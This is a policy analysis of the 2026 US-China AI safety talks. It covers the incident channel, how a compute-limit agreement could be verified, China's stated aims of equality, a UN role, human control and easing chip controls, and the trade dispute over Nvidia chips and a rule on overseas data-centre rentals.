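# What China wants from an AI agreement with the United States, and whom it might trust to verify one

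## The talks so far and what would have to be verified

The United States and China are the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the other as its chief rival. In 2026 they reopened official talks on the dangers of AI, two years after a first meeting in Geneva. So far they have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Neither has accepted a published limit on what it may build or how it may use it, so there is nothing yet to verify. A limit would need verification because the most capable AI systems run on thousands of specialised chips in guarded buildings, and neither government is likely to trust the other's account of what happens inside. Any serious deal therefore depends on what Beijing wants in exchange for a limit and whose checks it would accept.

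### Official contacts, May 2024 to December 2026

Officials from the two governments held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024, under US President Joe Biden. They published no joint text and held no second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands, as the Czech news site Centrum.cz recalled in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

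Donald Trump and Xi struck a tariff truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. They have since extended it to 10 January 2027, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). In Beijing in May 2026 the two leaders agreed to launch a new round of AI safety talks, as Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.

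China and the United States did not hold the first session until September, and they held it as part of their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the Chinese commerce ministry's announcement, which said the session came under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism". He Lifeng, China's vice-premier and lead trade negotiator, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, led it in New York, according to a state television report on the financial news site 华尔街见闻, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Bessent then told CNBC that the two sides had agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, according to the news portal 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026). So the trade teams had agreed on the hotline before their leaders announced it.

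The Chinese officials who negotiate with Washington on AI safety also negotiate on tariffs. That arrangement may have been partly an American choice, so it may not be strong evidence of China's intentions. Bessent is the lead US official on relations with China generally, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, and He Lifeng was already his Chinese counterpart.

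Xi's visit to Washington followed within days. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) set the two governments' texts side by side. They match in substance, and both include a dialogue about risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council wrote "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by or in November. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), judged that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

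Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, for about an hour, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). The next day, Bessent said the two had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put that in writing. In the Chinese version, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) took from the state news agency Xinhua, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, which is much broader and vaguer. The two sides also agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability" (Global Times 2026, *China, US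 hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*).

It is unclear whether the separate November round took place. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November and were preparing it within the trade mechanism. No other outlet is known to have confirmed the date, and no account of the session had appeared by early December. That is only weak evidence that it was postponed, since officials can meet without announcing it.

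The next scheduled step was a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, planned for the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. There was little movement on AI in the weeks before the summit. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry attacked US curbs on remote access to computing power, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*. Qiu Wenxing, the minister at the Chinese embassy in Washington, called for closer coordination on AI safety in a speech on 3 December, according to 聯合新聞網's *美國會就職前 陸駐美公使：將與兩黨議員接觸 說明「為何要友好相處」*. The two countries' militaries had not yet finished a memorandum on preventing accidents, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

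### Four levels of agreement

AI agreements require different amounts of trust. Talks require the least, followed by incident warnings, then an exchange of testing methods, and finally binding limits on training or use. The two governments have agreed on paper to incident warnings and have said they hope to exchange testing methods.

Talks need no verification. Officials turn up or they don't, and a delegate who bluffs has broken no rule.

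Incident warnings are a harder case, partly because the channel still exists mostly in name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out at the time that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that for the channel to work, each government would need domestic rules requiring its big AI companies to report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for alerting each other, and would probably need some technical staff.

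Warnings about incidents that cross the border would need little checking for honesty. Triolo's example of a likely trigger is an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) breaking into websites in the other country, where the victims could notice and complain. But if a developer lost control of a model inside a laboratory for an afternoon and then regained it, the other government might never learn that it should have had a warning.

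At least one Chinese commentary account seems to have seen the problem. Yuyuan Tantian, which is tied to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for the November round in a post that 华尔街见闻 republished as *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. It wants the two sides to settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report, how quickly, and what information they must share. It also wants consequences for a side that fails to report. Penalising that failure requires some way to show that there was something to report, so the proposal would require a modest form of verification, though it doesn't use the word.

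The two countries are expected to exchange testing methods but have not yet done so. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed the exchange among the aims of the Shenzhen talks, and Reuters' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quoted Bessent's description of it as "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". A testing method needs little verification because the recipient can try it out, but test results need more. If a Chinese developer reports that its model refused to help with a cyberattack in 10,000 trials, Washington has to believe the number or find a way to check it.

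In the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri argues that the next topic worth discussing is what developers must do before they release a system. That would go well beyond exchanging methods. A duty to test is a rule that a company can secretly break.

Binding limits have to be verified, because a state that secretly trains a larger model than the agreement allows gains an advantage, and its rival may find out too late to respond. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions looks like a limit on use, and if Bessent described it correctly, it is the most ambitious thing the two leaders have agreed on AI. But neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Without that definition, no inspector could tell what counts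 as a breach, so for practical purposes the understanding still belongs with the talks rather than with binding limits.

### What verification would involve

Verification means any process that gives one party evidence, beyond the other's word, that the other is keeping an agreed rule. Suppose, for example, that the two governments agreed to stop training large new models but to keep using the ones they had. The owner of a Chinese data centre would then have to give evidence that the centre was running models, not training them.

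The same chips can both train and run an AI model. Training means adjusting the billions of internal numbers, called weights, that determine the model's behaviour, usually over weeks and with an enormous amount of data. Running means using the weights, unchanged, to answer requests.

Training a model and serving it to customers look much alike from outside a data centre. A state can use its national technical means (its own satellites, sensors and intelligence) to find a big data centre and estimate how much power it draws. That shows roughly how busy the chips are, but almost nothing about what they are doing. An inspector inside could often tell training from serving by measuring traffic on the right cables. During large-scale training, thousands of chips have to keep exchanging updates to the model's weights, so the traffic between them is heavy and regular. When a model serves customers,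 smaller groups of chips work more or less independently, and the traffic follows users' requests.

Records allow a stronger check. The data centre keeps a log of every job that nobody can alter afterwards. The inspector picks entries at random and reruns them on a separate machine that both sides trust. If the log describes a job as answering requests and the rerun does not reproduce the recorded output, the owner has to explain the mismatch. If a fraction *f* of the entries is false, *n* random checks will find at least one false entry with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With one false entry in every hundred, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding one.

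The chips' owner could get around this in at least two ways. The owner could use undeclared chips, which will not show up in the log, so someone also has to count the chips. The owner could also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The chips then spend much of their time running the model, and the traffic on the cables may look like ordinary use.

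The checks also expose things that the owner has good reason to hide, such as the model's weights or customers' data. The usual solution is a device that examines the evidence inside the building and gives the inspector only a short verdict. This is sensible, but the host then has to be confident that the device leaks nothing, and the other government has to be confident that the verdict is true.

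### Developer, validator and operator

A device of that kind needs a developer to make it, a validator to test that it works and contains nothing hidden, and an operator to run it and report the results. One body could do all three jobs, but a state has different things to fear from each, so it might accept a body in one job and refuse it in another.

A hostile developer could hide a way to copy data or shut down the host's chips in the device. But the developer doesn't need to enter the data centre, and if it publishes the design and supplies spare units, the host's own engineers can take them apart. A validator can do harm by missing a flaw, or by finding one and keeping it secret for later use, so the host can protect itself by appointing its own validator alongside the other side's. The operator is the hardest to guard against because it has continuing access to the device, and perhaps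 to the site, and writes the report that might accuse the host of cheating. Its home government might press it to report a particular finding.

Whether China would trust an institute or agency depends on whether its job is to build, test or run the verification device. Beijing could plausibly accept a device designed by an American university if a Chinese institute had examined every component, yet still refuse to let Americans run it in Guizhou. An international organisation with few engineers would be poorly suited to developing the device but might be acceptable as its operator. Washington has the same worries in reverse, because a device built, tested and run only by Chinese bodies would suit Beijing but prove nothing to anyone else.

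### Who speaks for China

No known official Chinese statement names a body that Beijing would accept or reject for any of these jobs. China's position on verifiers therefore has to be inferred, and the reliability of the inference depends on the standing of the people behind the evidence.

Statements by leaders and ministries count the most, but each ministry has its own area of responsibility. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the foreign ministry when the AI dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the competent department but did not name it, according to 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. The commerce ministry is the obvious candidate because it had announced the first session two weeks earlier. Its statements on the dialogue probably count for more than the foreign ministry's general remarks about AI.

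The authoritative party newspapers rank next, above all the *People's Daily*, whose editorials and commentaries on foreign policy reflect the leadership's line. The *Global Times* belongs to the same group, but its own opinions have much less authority than the ministry statements it quotes. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account, is hard to rank. It says it has spoken to people involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations, which would make it better informed than most professors, but Beijing could easily disown its posts.

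State-linked institutes, such as the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), rank below the party press. CnAISDA is a network of Chinese institutions that serves as the counterpart to foreign governments' AI safety institutes. People at these institutes may advise ministries, but they can also float ideas that no minister has approved. Individual scholars come last. Abiri's article is evidence that a Chinese outlet will print an argument for duties before release, but not that any ministry wants them.

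Scholars and institute staff can discuss the design of a verification scheme at length because they cannot commit China to anything, while the officials who can commit it have kept to generalities. China's record with foreign inspectors helps to fill the gap, because letting an inspector into a sensitive site, or refusing to, has greater consequences for a government than a statement at a conference. Where that record conflicts with a scholar's proposal, the record deserves more weight, with some allowance for the fact that none of those inspectors came to look at an AI data centre.

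## What the Chinese government says it wants

China has made fairly consistent demands in its official statements on AI. It wants the United States to treat it as an equal and stop blocking China's access to technology, the United Nations to lead on global rules, and AI to stay under human control. It also seems to value the dialogue itself as a way to steady the wider relationship. Chinese officials have said much less about how either government would check that the other was keeping its promises.

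### How each government described the meetings

A readout is a government's published account of a meeting. Officials choose what goes into it, so differences between two governments' readouts of the same meeting can show what each wanted from it, or at least what each wanted the public to notice.

The biggest difference came after the May summit in Beijing. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May does not mention AI, although it covers 200 Boeing aircraft and more than 400 beef plants. Two days later Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, announced that the leaders had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. American officials had discussed it only in interviews. Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep advanced models away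 from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing. Beijing therefore put the dialogue on the official record first. It may have cared more about the dialogue, or the White House may have thought that trade deals were more popular.

The American and Chinese announcements in September differed mainly in what they called the technology. The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), kept to the usual term, but the White House claimed that Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel, oppose tolls* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *AI合作机制偏美方思路？*.

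The name hardly matters, but the episode is a reason to be cautious about American accounts of what Xi has agreed to. In a similar case in May, the White House wrote that Xi had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon and had confirmed the goal of denuclearizing North Korea. Chinese statements affirmed neither, as the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* pointed out.

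This matters most for the Shenzhen meeting in November, because the boldest claims about it come only from Americans. Bloomberg noted afterwards in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* (The Straits Times) that Washington had yet to publish its own account, and no formal readout seems to have followed. The White House did publish a notice about a Fox News interview that day, *ICYMI* (2026).

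Trump then told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were going to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) says nobody has explained what the guardrails would look like or when the two governments would negotiate them. In an NBC interview about a visit to China, Trump said that he and Xi thought it was good to have guardrails, at least on a minimal basis. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not got into definitions, as HuffPost Greece reported, crediting Reuters. This is only Trump's account of the conversation, and it does not establish that he and Xi agreed on minimum guardrails.

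The Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting has much less on AI. The English text, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence about it, in which Xi called for human control and asked for closer coordination against safety risks. The text does not mention guardrails, a rule on military decisions, the dialogue, or the incident channel.

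Those omissions are weak evidence, because the English text is probably an abridgement. It also leaves out a sentence about managing disagreements that The Straits Times quoted from Xi, and a call for wider cooperation on AI that the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa attributed to Trump. A fuller Chinese version might mention the incident channel.

The Chinese press covered Trump's guardrails remark in softer words. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reported him as saying that the two countries "could" work together on safeguards. China does not appear to have denied either the guardrails or the understanding on military decisions, so both claims may be accurate, but they are poor evidence of what Beijing would sign.

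### Talks that steady the relationship

When the two governments met in Geneva in 2024, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese team. The agencies that usually handle technical AI governance, including the science ministry and the internet regulator, played a supporting role. Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the talks largely as a way to stabilise relations with Washington, much as it had seen earlier talks on climate change. The American team, from the National Security Council and the State Department, was more interested in specific risks.

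Trade negotiators have since taken over from the diplomats, but Beijing still seems to see the talks in much the same way. The commerce ministry announced the dialogue as one of ten results of the September trade talks, alongside tariff cuts and coal imports, according to Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*. Guo said on 28 September that the dialogue was part of building a constructive relationship with the United States, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

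A government that wants talks mainly for this reason can be happy for them to continue even if they never produce a limit. It may also stop them to show displeasure about something else. China suspended its climate talks with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In the Shenzhen readout, Xi's warning about Taiwan comes directly after his sentence on AI.

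This would be a serious problem for verification, because inspections that depended on the general state of relations would be most likely to stop in a crisis, when each side would most want to know what the other was doing. Washington could also withdraw. An agreement could try to protect inspections, for example by requiring several months' notice before either side withdrew, but neither government has publicly discussed anything of the kind.

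### Equal standing

In May, Guo called China and the United States "two major AI powers". That same week, Trump said America was leading "by a lot", and Bessent said China was substantially behind, although he also spoke of "two AI superpowers". Chinese officials have an obvious reason to prefer to present the two countries as peers.

A small change in the American texts suggests that this matters to the Chinese government. In its May fact sheet, the White House wrote of a relationship built on "fairness and reciprocity". By September the phrase had become "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", which Guo and Xi have since used. The word "respect" probably came from Beijing, though no public record of the drafting confirms it.

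China was making this demand before the current talks began. In October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement of principles on AI, which states that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system.

Chinese officials have not spelled out what equality would mean for verification. The natural reading is that inspections would have to run both ways, with Chinese inspectors (or inspectors China trusts) getting the same access in the United States as American inspectors got in China. Washington would find that hard to accept if it believes American laboratories are ahead, since they would have more to lose from a leak. Inspecting only Chinese data centres, perhaps in return for chips, would avoid that problem but would look to Beijing like supervision by a rival. Of the positions in the official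 texts, equality probably has the clearest consequence for who could run a verification device. A purely American operator would not satisfy it unless a Chinese operator did the same job in the United States.

### The United Nations and the right to develop

On 28 September, a foreign reporter asked Guo whether the new dialogue was closer to the American approach to AI governance than to China's. The reporter said China had long promoted broad, multilateral governance, while Washington preferred a narrower approach focused on safety and warnings between particular parties. Guo did not answer yes or no. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he said China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to the United States.

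The two positions are compatible up to a point. In the 2023 Initiative, China supports UN discussions on creating an international institution to govern AI. It wants developing countries to have a greater voice, and it wants rules to be based on broad agreement among countries rather than decisions by a small group. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also backed a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI governance. An incident line between Washington and Beijing doesn't conflict with any of these aims.

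It is harder to tell whether China would insist on a UN role in a deal with real limits. One could argue that the ministry repeats the UN line mostly to reassure other governments, and then deals with Washington, as it did in September. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. Those governments would presumably dislike two powers writing the rules.

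China's acceptance of an incident line without the UN in September shows little about whether it would let foreigners into its data centres under a purely bilateral agreement, because an incident line needs no inspectors. UN involvement could make inspections easier for Beijing to defend at home, since officials could present them as a duty to the world rather than a concession to the United States. This is a guess, and no official has said it.

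US opposition is currently an obstacle to a UN scheme. At the Asia-Pacific summit in November, Trump said that the United States opposed any form of "globalist" regulation of AI and would not allow it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. An agreement would probably have to give the UN a role small enough for Washington to tolerate but visible enough for Beijing to cite.

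### Technology restrictions

China has opposed what it calls technology blockades for at least as long as it has been interested in AI safety talks. In the 2023 Initiative, it objected to countries that disrupt the AI supply chain through technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", and to exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. This fairly clearly referred to American export controls, which ban or require a license for the sale of listed goods abroad. Chinese officials complained to their American counterparts about the controls on AI chips in Geneva in 2024, according to Geopolitechs.

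The complaint has continued alongside the new dialogue. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit on 18 November, Xi called for trade and investment barriers to be removed, according to The Standard's *China's Xi calls for greater international cooperation on AI*. Two days earlier, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries had both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

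But the demand is missing from the texts that deal directly with the AI dialogue. The September announcement doesn't mention chips, and neither does Xi's sentence on AI in the English account of Shenzhen, though he separately asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. So the published record doesn't show Beijing making access to technology a formal condition of safety talks.

The clearest hint of conditions comes from a *People's Daily* commentary on AI cooperation with the United States, published on 1 June, two weeks after the Beijing summit. It opened warmly, but the consultancy Trivium China summed up its message in the headline *US-China AI safety talk comes with conditions* (2026). Stating terms in a newspaper commentary is convenient because the ministries can pursue them in the talks or quietly drop them.

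Beijing has good reason to keep AI safety and chips formally separate. If it said outright that it would discuss safety only in return for chips, it would appear not to take the dangers seriously and would give American opponents of the dialogue an easy argument. It has no need to say so, because the trade teams run the AI talks and can raise chips as the next agenda item.

### Human control

Xi's most frequent phrase about AI is that it must always remain under human control. It was in the 2023 Initiative, and he repeated it at the White House on 24 September and again in Shenzhen. At the White House he added that the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

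This is the easiest of China's positions for Washington to endorse, partly because it is so vague. It might mean that an operator can always switch a system off, that a person has to approve each use of force, or that the state supervises the companies that build AI. A government could meet one of these standards without meeting the others.

The two governments would have to choose particular cases before an inspector could check compliance with Xi's phrase. For example, they might agree that an AI agent may not access an outside network without prior approval from a named person, and that the company must record each approval. The inspector could then compare those records with the network's own logs.

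The two governments seem closer on the misuse of AI by others. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reported that, according to China's readout of the September talks, Xi had suggested jointly preventing the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Bessent's list of possible topics, according to Yeni Şafak, included agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In the 2023 Initiative, China had already called for joint work against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals.

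An agreement about misuse of AI by third parties is attractive because neither government has to suspect the other of wanting that misuse. It would still need some checking. Each government would want to know that the other's companies were guarding their models properly, since a thief could take a dangerous model from the less careful of the two. The governments may also agree less about what "misuse" means than their shared use of the word suggests, since in Geneva the American side raised the misuse of AI by China itself.

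### Would China accept a pause?

In public statements about AI, Chinese officials nearly always mention development together with governance, as Guo did in May. At the White House, Xi used the phrase "develop and manage". Some reports in 2026 said Chinese diplomats had suggested a pause in AI development, but nothing in the September announcement or the English account of Shenzhen supports those reports.

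Trump gave a different account of the Chinese position before the September summit. He wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Given his dislike of regulation, he more likely meant that he wanted no new rules than that he wanted a freeze on development. Xi talked about managing AI at the White House but did not repeat the point.

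China could privately suggest a pause and publicly refuse to slow down without contradicting itself, depending on the kind of pause. If both countries froze their best models at their current level, China would be accepting the American lead that Trump and Bessent describe. If they instead agreed that nobody should build anything more capable than the best existing model, American developers would have to stop immediately, while Chinese developers could continue until they caught up. A Chinese diplomat might reasonably suggest the second kind of pause while the foreign ministry rejected the first.

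The second kind would also be much harder to verify, because inspectors would have to let Chinese training runs continue and judge how capable the resulting models were. Under a freeze, any large training run would be a violation. Without an official text supporting either version, a pause doesn't belong on the list of things China says it wants.

### What the official texts contain about checking

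Neither the September announcement nor the English Shenzhen readout mentions verification. This is very weak evidence that Chinese officials oppose inspections, because even an official who wanted them had no limit for inspectors to check.

The standing texts contain more, but nothing close to inspection by another country. The 2023 Initiative called for AI technologies that people can review, monitor and trace, and for a system of testing based on how risky a model is. The 2025 Action Plan added the sharing of threat information, emergency arrangements, and ways to trace what AI services produce, and it called for countries to exchange good practice on safety. The incident channel and the planned exchange of testing methods fit within that programme, so Beijing gave up nothing by agreeing to them.

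Chinese regulators already require companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many generative AI services to the public, so "review" in a Chinese government text most naturally means review by those regulators. The records that companies keep for a domestic regulator could also be useful to a foreign inspector, who would not have to ask for a new set. But neither the Initiative nor the Action Plan commits China to showing them to anyone abroad.

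*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) is the most systematic comparison of what the two countries have written about AI. Siddiqui and colleagues read more than 40 government and company documents in the original languages and sorted the contents by the risks raised and the remedies proposed. They found strong or moderate overlap on several subjects, including worries about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, and support for involving many kinds of organisation in governance.

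This is useful for choosing topics for a first meeting, since both sides would have something to say about them. It is weaker evidence about a deal, because most such documents concern what a country asks of its own companies, and some are the companies' own policies, which bind no government. Regulators in both countries could want transparent algorithms and still refuse to let the other country see theirs. The study also predates the 2026 talks, so it doesn't cover what either government has since said about the dialogue or the incident channel.

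## What China has asked for and refused in talks over chips and models

China's trade negotiators have been more specific about chips than its official statements on AI have. Their requests are some evidence of what Beijing values, but any government can ask for more than it expects to get. Beijing's refusals may be better evidence, because a government gives something up when it turns away goods its own companies want to buy.

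### Requests on memory, chips and listed companies

Training a large model takes an enormous number of calculations, so the number and speed of a company's chips limit how large a model it can train in a reasonable time. The chips also need a constant flow of data, and without high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory mounted beside the processor), they sit idle much of the time.

By August 2025, Chinese officials had told experts in Washington that they wanted looser export controls on this memory as part of a trade deal, according to a Financial Times report carried in Dawn's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025). China argued that the controls made it harder for Chinese firms to produce their own AI chips, according to Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025). Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could use the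 memory in its own products. The request reached the press through private conversations, and the officials may have been testing the American reaction.

China had already used the trade talks to defend Huawei. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. China complained through the trade mechanism, and the department softened its press release to warn of "risks". The Chinese commerce ministry said the new wording changed nothing important and asked Washington to correct its practices immediately, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025).

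China has had more success with entity listings, which require suppliers to get a license before selling controlled goods to a named company. In 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applied these restrictions to affiliates of listed companies as well. Less than two months later, it suspended that change until November 2026 because of the trade negotiations with China, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *BIS export controls 2025 year review and 2026 mid year update*. BIS has since prolonged the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

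Beijing made a similar concession. In April 2025 it barred exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to 16 American entities. It later suspended the ban. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). Exporters must still apply for a license to supply any of the 16, so the ministry can still refuse individual applications.

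China's public requests in 2026 were more general. In June the commerce ministry asked Washington to end "discriminatory measures" after the US moved to close loopholes in its chip controls, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*. On 30 July China's top trade official expressed "serious concern" to his American counterparts about the latest US restrictions, according to CNA's *China expresses 'serious concern' over latest US trade restrictions* (2026).

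On chipmaking equipment, Beijing seems most worried that controls will tighten. The Match Act, a bill in Congress, would press Japan and the Netherlands to align their restrictions with American ones. It could affect sales of the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. According to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026), Triolo said Chinese officials would treat any new controls as a violation of the Busan truce and had probably sought assurances against them in September. If he is right, China's immediate request is for no new controls, which Washington could grant much more easily than a repeal of existing ones.

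### Refusing American chips

Nvidia, the American company that designs the most widely used AI chips, made a weaker chip called the H20 to comply with US rules on sales to China. The US government banned those sales anyway in April 2025, then reversed the ban in July. Chinese regulators responded by questioning Nvidia about possible hidden functions in the chip and discouraging Chinese companies from buying it.

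In January 2026, BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider licenses for the more powerful H200 and similar chips case by case. The conditions included third-party testing in the United States, checks on customers, and safeguards against remote use, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*. According to LatestLY's *Korean Chipmakers Face Critical Trade-offs over China Exports Post Trump-Xi Talks* (2026), by May Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, for up to 75,000 chips each, which would total as many as 750,000.

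Beijing wanted far fewer. The Korea Times reported that it resisted pressure from Trump and Nvidia to allow imports of the H200, and later let a few companies buy capped quantities. Nvidia took a $400 million charge for excess H200 stock in the first half of the year.

The likely explanation is that Beijing wants China to make its own chips. Chinese chipmakers need sales to fund better products, and a company that fills its data centre with H200s has less reason to buy from Huawei. The research firm TrendForce expected foreign suppliers' share of China's AI server market to fall from 34% in 2025 to 21% in 2026. But Beijing let in some H200s, presumably because Chinese AI developers still needed them.

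Beijing may instead have been holding out for better chips. Washington had not agreed to sell more advanced designs such as Nvidia's B30A, according to the news site Domino Theory, and buying the H200 eagerly would have given Beijing less reason to expect them. If the United States offered the B30A and Beijing capped those purchases too, self-reliance would fairly clearly be its priority. So far, the record suggests only that China values the means of making chips more than it values older American chips.

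### The November rule on overseas data centres

Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such rentals would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

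BIS released a rule against these rentals on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. A supplier now needs a license if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from restricted countries. Those countries are China (including Macau) and others under US arms embargoes, such as Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so the rule also covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

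The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. A Chinese company with approval to buy 75,000 H200s could therefore import 100 times as many as it could rent abroad before its supplier needed a license. The low rental threshold makes more sense for newer chips, which Washington won't sell to China at all but which Chinese companies could previously rent.

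Splitting the work between linked data centres doesn't avoid the rule, because BIS adds the centres' capacity together. The rule also covers a foreign customer that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf, as the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explained.

Suppliers also need licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities.

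BIS will consider license applications case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban. It also exempts computing used only to recommend products or content, although Katten noted that the preamble seems to contradict that exemption. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That gives them until about 17 February 2027, more than five weeks after the trade truce is due to expire. Washington could therefore offer generous licensing as part of a truce extension without withdrawing the rule.

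BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the drafting. Bessent therefore leads both the American side of the AI talks and a department that helped to write the chip rule, so Chinese negotiators would find it hard to treat the two subjects as unrelated. But they may not see the rule as a settled American decision. Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule to the controversy over Jensen Huang, previously the industry's best-known opponent of the controls, who had just resigned as head of Nvidia.

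### China's reply and its rare-earth leverage

The Chinese commerce ministry responded on 17 November. It called the rule a departure from the two leaders' consensus and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, but also asked for a return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*.

The choice was awkward for Beijing because the rule threatened Chinese AI developers' supply of computing power but was likely to bring Chinese chipmakers more customers. In response, investors drove shares in the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.AI down by more than 6% and shares in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, up by as much as 9%.

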